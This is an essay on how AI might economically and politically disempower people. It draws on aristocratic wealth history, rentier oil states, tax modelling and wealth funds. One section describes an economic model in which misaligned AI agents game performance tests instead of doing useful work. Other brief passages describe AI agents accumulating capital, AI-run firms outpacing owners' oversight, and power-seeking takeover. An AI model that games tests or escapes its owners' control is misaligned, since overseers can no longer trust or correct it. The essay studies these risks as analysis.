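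Millidge also thinks that people would probably live better than they do now, so the two disagree less about the facts than about whether relative disempowerment is bad. Barnett's critics asked how people could keep their property once AI systems were much stronger than they were. He answered that each of us is already far weaker than everyone else combined, and the law protects us anyway. One critic asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a law that kept humans out of their forests. Barnett's comparison is less convincing than the chimpanzee one, because the people who uphold today's laws also rely on them for protection, and AI systems might not need to.

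### What happened to the peers' wealth

Land became less important. Allen estimates that profits in industrial Britain grew partly at landowners' expense. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), owners of natural resources, including land, now receive only about 5 percent of the world's income, much less than in the distant past.

British farm rents fell after the 1870s, when cheap American wheat and refrigerated food began to arrive. The historian F. M. L. Thompson found that many landowners' farm income dropped sharply in the 15 or 20 years after 1878, sometimes by half. By the 1920s land yielded about 3 percent a year, compared with 7 or 8 percent on securities. J. V. Beckett estimated that a quarter of the land of England changed hands between 1917 and 1921. But he found that in 1980 half of the large landowners still held all or much of the core estate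 their family had owned a century earlier.

Historians had relied mostly on the papers of particular families. Matthew Bond and Julien Morton instead collected probate records, which give the value of what a person leaves at death, for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018. In *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), they report that peers' wealth did not decline during the farming depression, even relative to the rest of the economy, and that holders of older titles were getting richer too. The serious decline came with the Second World War, although very rich businessmen joining the peerage had hidden some earlier losses.

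According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, peers who died in the early twentieth century left an average of more than £20 million in today's money, which later fell to about £5 million. From the 1980s their wealth recovered to Victorian levels, adjusted for inflation, but not relative to other people's wealth.

This timing doesn't fit Millidge's account well. If new kinds of capital had ruined the old rich, peers should have lost ground while industry was overtaking farming, and the owners of industry should have done better. But the business peers, among them tobacco manufacturers, started out much richer than the landed peers and lost so much that the difference disappeared. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, find that the peers' losses followed those of rich people generally, and they blame postwar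 politics and taxes more than anything peculiar to aristocrats. Parliament had set the top rate of tax on inheritance at 8 percent in 1894 and raised it to 80 percent after the Second World War.

Some of the decline may not be real, because high taxes encouraged rich families to move wealth into trusts, which probate records miss. The economic historian Neil Cummins estimates that hidden wealth explains 20 to 32 percent of the fall in the richest Britons' wealth up to 1992. Bond and Morton also left out land held in legal settlements, which many great families used, because the records did not include it until 1926. Their finding that peers' wealth did not follow farmland prices is weaker than it sounds, because they measured the peers' other wealth far better than their land.

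According to the historian David Cannadine, the richest aristocrats had also prepared by selling assets from the 1880s onwards and investing the money in a wide range of company shares, much as an index fund does. So owning capital protected peers' living standards quite well, as Barnett says, but it did much less to protect their political power. Parliament limited the powers of the House of Lords in 1911, when peers were about as rich as they would ever be, and later parliaments imposed the highest taxes on their estates.

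Few other people had such protection. In *Where Is the Middle Class?* (2021), Cummins used 60 million death and probate records to show that the wealth the richest 1 percent lost during the twentieth century went mostly to the rest of the richest 20 to 30 percent. Most people still died with nothing. Most Britons gained from industrialisation through wages and votes. If AI removed the wages, the peers' comfortable decline would show what to expect only for the minority who already owned something.

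### Can an index fund follow the new wealth?

The aristocrats Cannadine describes could buy railway shares because railway companies sold them to the public. Millidge points out that index funds mostly hold established firms, while new firms produce much of the growth in a technological revolution. Some new firms grow so quickly on their own profits that they hardly need outside investors.

Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. A fund that owned every listed company would therefore own 81 percent of the total. If private firms then grew by 20 percent a year and listed firms by 5 percent, and no private firm went public, the fund's share would fall to 53 percent in ten years. Its investors would lose ground only in relative terms, since their holdings would still grow by 63 percent.

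The person replying for Kulveit gave the example that most people in the United States and Canada could not then legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Other commenters answered that the same rules would also stop AI systems from investing. The restriction would therefore concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, as Davidson expects, without giving AI systems any advantage over people.

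Picking the winners in advance is also hard. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that the computing revolution did not enrich IBM, nor the internet Yahoo. He recommends index funds even to someone who expects AI to transform the economy. An index fund is imperfect but probably still the best protection for an ordinary saver, though most people have little to put into one.

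### AI systems that save

Moving wealth from one person to another does not change humanity's share. For everybody to lose out, AI systems would have to acquire capital themselves, and Millidge describes how this might happen. Suppose people own all the computers and rent them to independent AI agents for $10 an hour. An agent that earns $12 keeps $2, which it can invest. To prevent this, people would have to act as a single monopolist and charge each agent exactly what it could earn. Feudal landlords came close to this because a field's yield was predictable, but they could not judge what a factory on the same field would earn.

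Even a small loss of ownership adds up if it repeats. The table shows the share of all capital that people would still own if they started with all of it and lost a fixed percentage of their share in each round of investment.

| Lost in each round | People's share after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 5%, but people recover 5% of what AI systems own | 67% | 50% |

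If some of the AI systems' capital returned to people, for example through taxes, people's share would settle at a level that depended on how fast capital moved in each direction, as the last row shows. Millidge's conclusion that people must capture all the new wealth or eventually lose their position is therefore too strong.

Davidson thinks AI agents would accumulate little wealth. If an agent earns $12 an hour and costs $10 to run, somebody will start more copies until the pay for that work falls to about $10, and the agents will have nothing to save. One critic answered that by this reasoning no company could grow. Some companies earn more than their costs because they are large or have a network of users, and AI systems might do the same. Davidson accepted that AI systems' earnings would not fall all the way to cost.

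The more basic question is why AI systems would own anything. They have no right to property today, and competition does not obviously require giving them one. Davidson could tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the proceeds. Millidge sees little economic reason to build independent agents. He expects them to appear through mistakes, through malice, or because firms keep granting a little more autonomy. He proposes preventing AI systems that can copy and support themselves without human control. His argument is therefore a good reason not to create such agents, but a much weaker reason to expect people to lose their capital if nobody creates them.

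### Owners who do not control what they own

AI systems could control capital without owning any of it. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and those who own a little of every company have little reason to learn more. Millidge thinks they can usually prevent only the worst abuses. If AI systems ran the companies and worked faster than any owner could follow, people might lose control of the economy long before their share of it shrank.

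Whether those systems served the owners would depend on how well people had aligned them. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the BIS, asks whether markets would keep slightly misaligned AI systems honest. In the model that Pinter (2026) sets out in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, each firm hands its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent can do useful work or divert some capacity to a task nobody wants, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem behind it. It tries to maximise

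(share of profit expected to survive losses × profit from useful work) + score from the unwanted task

The owner knows this but cannot dictate how the agent uses the capacity.

Prices discourage diversion. When agents divert more, firms' staff have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, and because agents care partly about profit, they gain more by returning to useful work.

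But Pinter assumes that diversion also makes a loss across the whole economy more likely. Suppose another hour is worth 10 to the agent whether it spends it on useful work or on the test score. A 20 percent chance of a loss that destroys half of all output lowers the value of the hour of useful work to 9, while the test score still counts for 10. The agent therefore diverts more, which raises the risk further. As a result, the same economy can settle with little diversion or with a great deal. Owners may also install too much AI, because each ignores the risk that its agents create for other firms.

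Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values to put into the model. Their central answers implied a single outcome with little diversion, a result he qualifies with "for now". Their pessimistic answers implied much larger losses. AI systems' own estimates of how far AI systems would misuse resources are weak evidence, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory. The discipline also works through wages in this model. If AI did nearly all the work, firms would have few wages left to cut, and the discipline would weaken just as people came to rely on their capital.

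Davidson expects mild misalignment to be temporary, because owners could put millions of AI researchers to work on fixing it. In his strongest case against this view, people keep using systems that divert nearly everything, because those who refuse fall behind. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still less likely than a takeover by power-seeking AI systems.

### If a few people own the machines

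Trammell and Patel consider the outcome that Davidson thinks more likely, in which people keep the capital but own it very unequally. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers then and accumulating it raised their wages, as it eventually did in Allen's account of industrial Britain. With robots that need no workers, accumulating capital would no longer raise wages, and Piketty's argument would hold.

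They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything.

| What is measured | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| American incomes before taxes and benefits | 0.42 |
| Incomes in South Africa in 2014, the highest on record | 0.63 |
| American wealth | 0.75 |
| American holdings of listed shares | well over 0.9 |
| Incomes after full automation (illustration) | 0.95 |

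If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to the level of wealth inequality, about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because homes make up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a modest house contributes nothing to making robots. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth.

Incomes might then keep diverging. Suppose two heirs each receive $1 million and earn 8 percent a year. One reinvests everything and the other spends half of the return. After 50 years the first has $47 million and the second $7 million. Today the second heir's children could make up some of the difference by working, and new entrepreneurs can overtake old fortunes. Neither would be possible if machines did all the work, including starting companies. Poor countries would also struggle to catch up with richer ones, since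 they have done so largely by equipping cheap labour with better machines.

Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. Reaching it would require machines to replace people perfectly in everything, or capital to grow forever without its return falling too low to attract savers. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because it makes existing machines obsolete. If a chip worth $100 adds $40 a year to output and loses $20 of its value, its owner earns 20 percent. If better chips arrive sooner and the chip loses $37, the owner earns 3 percent and may stop investing. Albrecht thinks capital's share could settle at 50, 60 or 70 percent.

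This objection is strong against the end point but weaker against the worry about inequality. Suppose again that the richest tenth receive 30 percent of wages and 75 percent of capital income. If capital's share of all income rises from 40 to 70 percent, their share rises from 48 to 61.5 percent, half the increase that would follow if wages disappeared entirely.

Trammell has since questioned the premise himself. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers "human-intrinsic" goods, such as a concert that people attend because the performers are human. Like Korinek and Suh's "nostalgic jobs", such goods could lead the owners of capital to keep paying workers. Alexander names other forces that could break up fortunes, such as large families and taxes. He thinks it quite likely that voters would tax immortal billionaires more heavily than they tax today's rich.

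In *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that AI could dominate everything while property law stayed the same. The history of the British peers gives him some support. The law protected their ownership throughout, but Parliament changed what that ownership was worth to them once other people had the votes. Owners of AI would keep their wealth only on terms that a government kept enforcing, and everyone else's chance of a share would depend on whether that government still needed them.

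## Oil states, and governments that do not depend on their citizens' work

People who own nothing and lose their wages have to rely on the state. Governments may have served such people partly because they needed them. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly traced the growth of European states to war. Rulers needed soldiers and money, and the people who supplied both could ask for something in return. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to schools and voting rights. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law and democracy followed about two generations later.

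AI could weaken this dependence in several ways. If AI firms produced most of the wealth, they would also pay most of the tax. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems could also draft and apply laws, which officials now do with some discretion. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring the result or curtailing people's rights.

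In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that if all work were automated, the economy would no longer need ordinary people, and powerful organisations would have little reason to invest in them. The name is adapted from the "resource curse", the idea that oil and minerals often harm the countries that have them. Oil offers a partial test of the argument, because some governments already live on money that their citizens did not earn. Political scientists call these rentier states.

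### Does oil keep rulers in power?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and examined how the score changed with fuel exports as a share of the economy. He controlled for income per head, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and the country's score five years earlier. He estimated that oil dependence at the level of Kuwait or Nigeria lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

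Oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, which partly offsets oil's negative effect on democracy. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers a field producing $10 billion of oil a year.

| Income per head before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

In the middle row, the economy grows from $34.4 billion to $44.4 billion, and oil makes up 22.5 percent of it. On Ross's estimates, that dependence on oil lowers the country's democracy score by 0.78 points, while the higher income raises it by 0.24. In a rich country, the same oil field is a small part of the economy and does little damage to democracy. Ross notes that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

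Ross's evidence on why oil has this effect is weaker. If governments listen to people because they tax them, countries that raise more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales should be more democratic. They were, but controlling for these taxes shrank the effect of oil by only 17 percent, and the link between taxes and democracy faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one. Government spending and military budgets each explained even less of the oil effect. Ross also cites John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who found that heavy taxation in the region had produced revolts but hardly any pressure for democracy. Ross's measure of taxation includes taxes on company profits, so a government relying on corporation tax from AI firms would not look like a rentier state in his data.

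Another of his results fits the argument about AI better. Exports of food and other crops did not make countries less democratic. Ross's explanation is that farming employs many people and its earnings go mostly to private growers, whereas oil needs few workers and its earnings go to the state.

### Two centuries of data

A comparison like Ross's can miss lasting differences between countries. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil. Economists and political scientists deal with this by comparing each country with its own past, a method called fixed effects. In a footnote, Ross reports that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

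Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the claim that natural resources hold democracy back. Using data going back to 1800 and fixed effects, they found no sign of this. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had benefited politically or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, oil made no clear difference. From about 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 of it per person a year. With a threshold of $500, the rate was five times as high. The result held with fixed effects. Haber and Menaldo had seen most oil countries become somewhat more democratic and taken this as evidence against a curse. Andersen and Ross point out that they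 did not compare these gains with those of other countries, which were larger.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s a few foreign companies controlled most of the oil trade outside the West and kept most of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, which suddenly gave rulers large incomes of their own.

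Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found that it had no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and civil rights. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries were on average more democratic than their neighbours. Ross's (2013) review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, makes a narrower claim, that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. That seems to be the most the evidence will support. It is a reason to worry about dictatorships that acquire AI wealth, but much weaker evidence on whether established democracies would decay.

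Private companies own the leading AI systems, so most governments today are closer to the position of oil states in 1960, before the nationalisations of the 1970s, than in 1980. A government would resemble a rentier state only after taking a large share of AI profits, which it would also have to do to support people who had lost their wages.

### Norway, Alaska and Kuwait

| | Norway | Alaska | Kuwait |
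|---|---|---|---|
| What citizens receive | Public services, partly paid for by a national fund | A yearly cheque, $1,702 in 2024 | State jobs, subsidies and free services |
| Taxes on personal income | High | None to the state, but federal tax | None |
| Say over the money | Parliament decides | Legislature decides, under pressure from voters | The emir decides |
| Institutions when oil money arrived | Long-established democracy | A new state in an old democracy | Ruling family under British protection |

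Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund that was worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant at the end of 2024. A spending rule lets the government use about 3 percent of the fund a year, or roughly $9,000 a person. Parliament votes on this spending with the rest of the budget, and nobody receives a personal payment. Norwegians also pay high taxes, so their government has continued to depend on their work.

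Alaskan voters approved an oil fund in 1976, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, children included, an equal share of its earnings. In 1999 about five in six voters rejected a proposal to spend some of those earnings on government. But when oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 payment to $1,022, about half of what the formula would have given. The state's supreme court ruled that the legislature could decide each year how much to pay, so Alaskans have no right to a fixed share. They can still vote out the people who set the dividend, and they argue about its size at every election.

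Kuwaiti citizens receive more than Alaskans do. The state employs most citizens who have jobs, and it provides free health care and education as well as cheap fuel and housing. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the government gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and free basic food for more than a year. Kuwait has had an elected parliament, more powerful than others in the Gulf, for much of the time since 1963, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

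Institutions that existed before oil probably explain much of this difference. Norway had a constitution in 1814 and votes for all adults by 1913, more than fifty years before it found oil. In Kuwait, merchants had some influence over the ruling family before oil, and Ross cites research by Jill Crystal showing that oil made the rulers less accountable to them. This comparison of one country before and after oil is better evidence than a comparison with Norway. Still, three cases cannot rule out other causes. Norway was also much richer than Kuwait when it struck oil, and Ross's estimates imply a mild effect there for that reason alone. Early institutions also do not guarantee that democracy will last. Venezuela held competitive elections while relying on oil revenue for four decades after 1958, but later lost them.

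Kuwait also complicates the claim that governments listen to people whose work they need. Foreigners make up about two thirds of its population and do most of its private-sector work. The economy depends on them as a group, but they have no vote and almost no influence, because the state can send any of them home and recruit others. AI could weaken workers' influence in the same way, by making each of them easier to replace well before machines can do all their work.

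### How much governments rely on taxing work

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models how automation would affect European budgets. Its tax rates for the European Union in 2023 show roughly where government revenue comes from.

| What governments tax | Average rate | Size, as share of the economy | Revenue, as share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | 37.0% | 51.9% | 19.2% |
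| Income from capital | 19.6% | 48.1% | 9.4% |
| Private consumption | 19.6% | 81.7% | 16.0% |

Capital income here includes the earnings of the self-employed. Taxes on employees' pay bring in about 43 percent of the three together, and much of the consumption tax comes out of wages too. If one percent of all income moves from workers to owners, governments lose 0.174 percent of the economy in revenue, the difference between the two rates. Bastani and colleagues' calculation then becomes

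change in deficit = 0.174 × fall in labour share + 1.196 × change in public services' share of the economy

The 1.196 is there because money that goes to public services also escapes the tax on private consumption.

In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of the tasks in private firms and 2.5 percent in public services. The economy grows by 12 percent, but the deficit widens by 0.87 percent of the economy. Nearly all of the wider deficit comes from the first part of the formula. The deficit widens most in countries where the gap between the two tax rates is wide. In Slovakia and Greece it grows by over three times as much as it does in Luxembourg or the Netherlands.

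Growth doesn't solve the problem because richer people want more health care and education, and these become more expensive. Teachers' and nurses' pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere, even though machines can do less of their work. If governments instead froze the quantity of services, the deficit would shrink by 1.54 percent of the economy. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without adding to the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent. Raising cash benefits only in line with prices would also save money, but pensioners and other recipients would fall behind everybody else.

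Bastani and colleagues describe these as scenarios, not forecasts. In their model everybody keeps a job and wages rise, so it leaves out what worries Kulveit and colleagues most. Their tax rates can still give a sense of the extreme case, in which the labour share falls to zero. Governments would then lose revenue worth about 9 percent of the economy. They could recover it by raising the average tax on capital income from 19.6 to 28.6 percent, which is less than workers pay now. That would keep schools and hospitals open but give nothing to people without wages. Replacing half of their lost take-home pay would require a rate of about 45 percent, and replacing all of it about 61 percent.

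Such rates are possible only if the owners stay where the government can tax them. When Bastani and colleagues assume that foreigners supply the extra capital, the deficit grows even if services are frozen, because the owners spend their income abroad and may pay their taxes there. Most countries have no leading AI company, so they could lose the tax on wages without gaining any new wealth to tax.

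### Token taxes

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a tax designed for this difficulty. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process, and AI companies already charge by the token. A government would add a percentage to the bill. AI companies can move their profits to low-tax countries by transferring software and patents to a subsidiary there. A token tax would be harder to avoid because it would be collected by the country where people use the AI, and companies cannot move their customers as easily as their profits.

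The cloud companies that run the models would check the figures, since they can see how much computing each AI company uses. They would first try to verify the token count from the outside, then fall back on a standard rate for that type of model, and finally inspect the system itself. Irwin, Wu and Barez admit that this leaves out firms that run models on their own computers, probably including many of the largest users. They also consider whether the countries with the leading AI companies would block the tax.

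For anyone worried about lost work, a larger problem with the proposal is that a token tax in this form would do nothing to slow the replacement of workers, though it might raise useful revenue. To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to final consumers and not to AI that one business buys from another. An insurer that replaced its claims department with AI agents would therefore not pay it, while a person who asked a chatbot for a recipe would. The tax on each automated task that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas modelled would fall on the insurer, but a government would find it much harder to collect.

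Irwin, Wu and Barez want governments to act before they lose the incentive to do so, and they also cite oil states. They write that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. Gulf citizens are therefore closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

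### Public funds and cash payments

A public wealth fund would give everyone a share of AI profits, as Alaska's fund does with oil. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed that large American companies hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their value every year, with a similar tax on land, and that the fund pay the proceeds to all adults. The size of the payments would depend on how much the fund owned. If capital received 80 percent of all income and the fund owned a quarter of the capital, it could pay everyone a fifth of the average income. Building such a stake would cost a government much less now, while wages still support most people, than after AI companies have grown.

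Researchers have mostly studied whether payments make people work less. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time. In an American trial that Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They were about two percentage points less likely to work than a comparison group, and worked just over an hour less a week. These effects are small, and they would matter less if machines did the work.

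Whether governments keep paying matters more. Alaska's dividend has lasted over forty years, although politicians have cut it. Iran began paying nearly all its citizens in late 2010 to make up for higher fuel and bread prices, and the payments were at first worth more than a quarter of a typical household's income. The government then left the sum unchanged for more than a decade while inflation destroyed most of its value, and Iranians had no effective way to vote for an increase.

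Kulveit and colleagues warn that even generous payments give the state economic leverage over the people who depend on them. Taxpayers can withhold some cooperation from the state, while people who live on its payments could lose them by protesting. Kuwait's gifts of 2011 show how a government can use money in this way. But people without wages are worse off if the government refuses to redistribute. Drago and Laine therefore propose making institutions more democratic, and bringing them closer to ordinary people, as AI becomes more powerful.

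### Where AI differs from oil

Governments could seize the oil industry in the 1970s because oil fields cannot leave the country. An AI company can move its headquarters and profits abroad and run its models in foreign data centres, which makes it harder for a state to become a rentier state or to pay for everyone's living. The exceptions are the few countries that have the companies, the chips and the electricity, above all the United States and China. If AI wealth creates rentier states, these two are the most likely, and only the United States is a democracy.

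Oil replaces tax revenue, but every oil state still needs human soldiers, officials and police, and has had to keep at least these groups loyal. AI could do their work too, so the record of oil states may understate the danger. That record also provides little evidence about societies where most people have no economic role, because citizens or migrants still do the work in every oil state.

The strongest reason to expect a better outcome is that citizens of democracies already have the vote. Displaced factory workers in America and Europe used theirs but gained little economically. Pensioners have done much better. Most no longer work, they pay little tax on wages and they would not fight in a war, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich democracies. Pensions have support partly because younger people expect to be old one day, and partly because people believe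 pensioners paid in during their working lives. People who had never had a job could not claim to have paid in. But they would have broader support than pensioners do, because if AI took over most work, most voters would be without wages.
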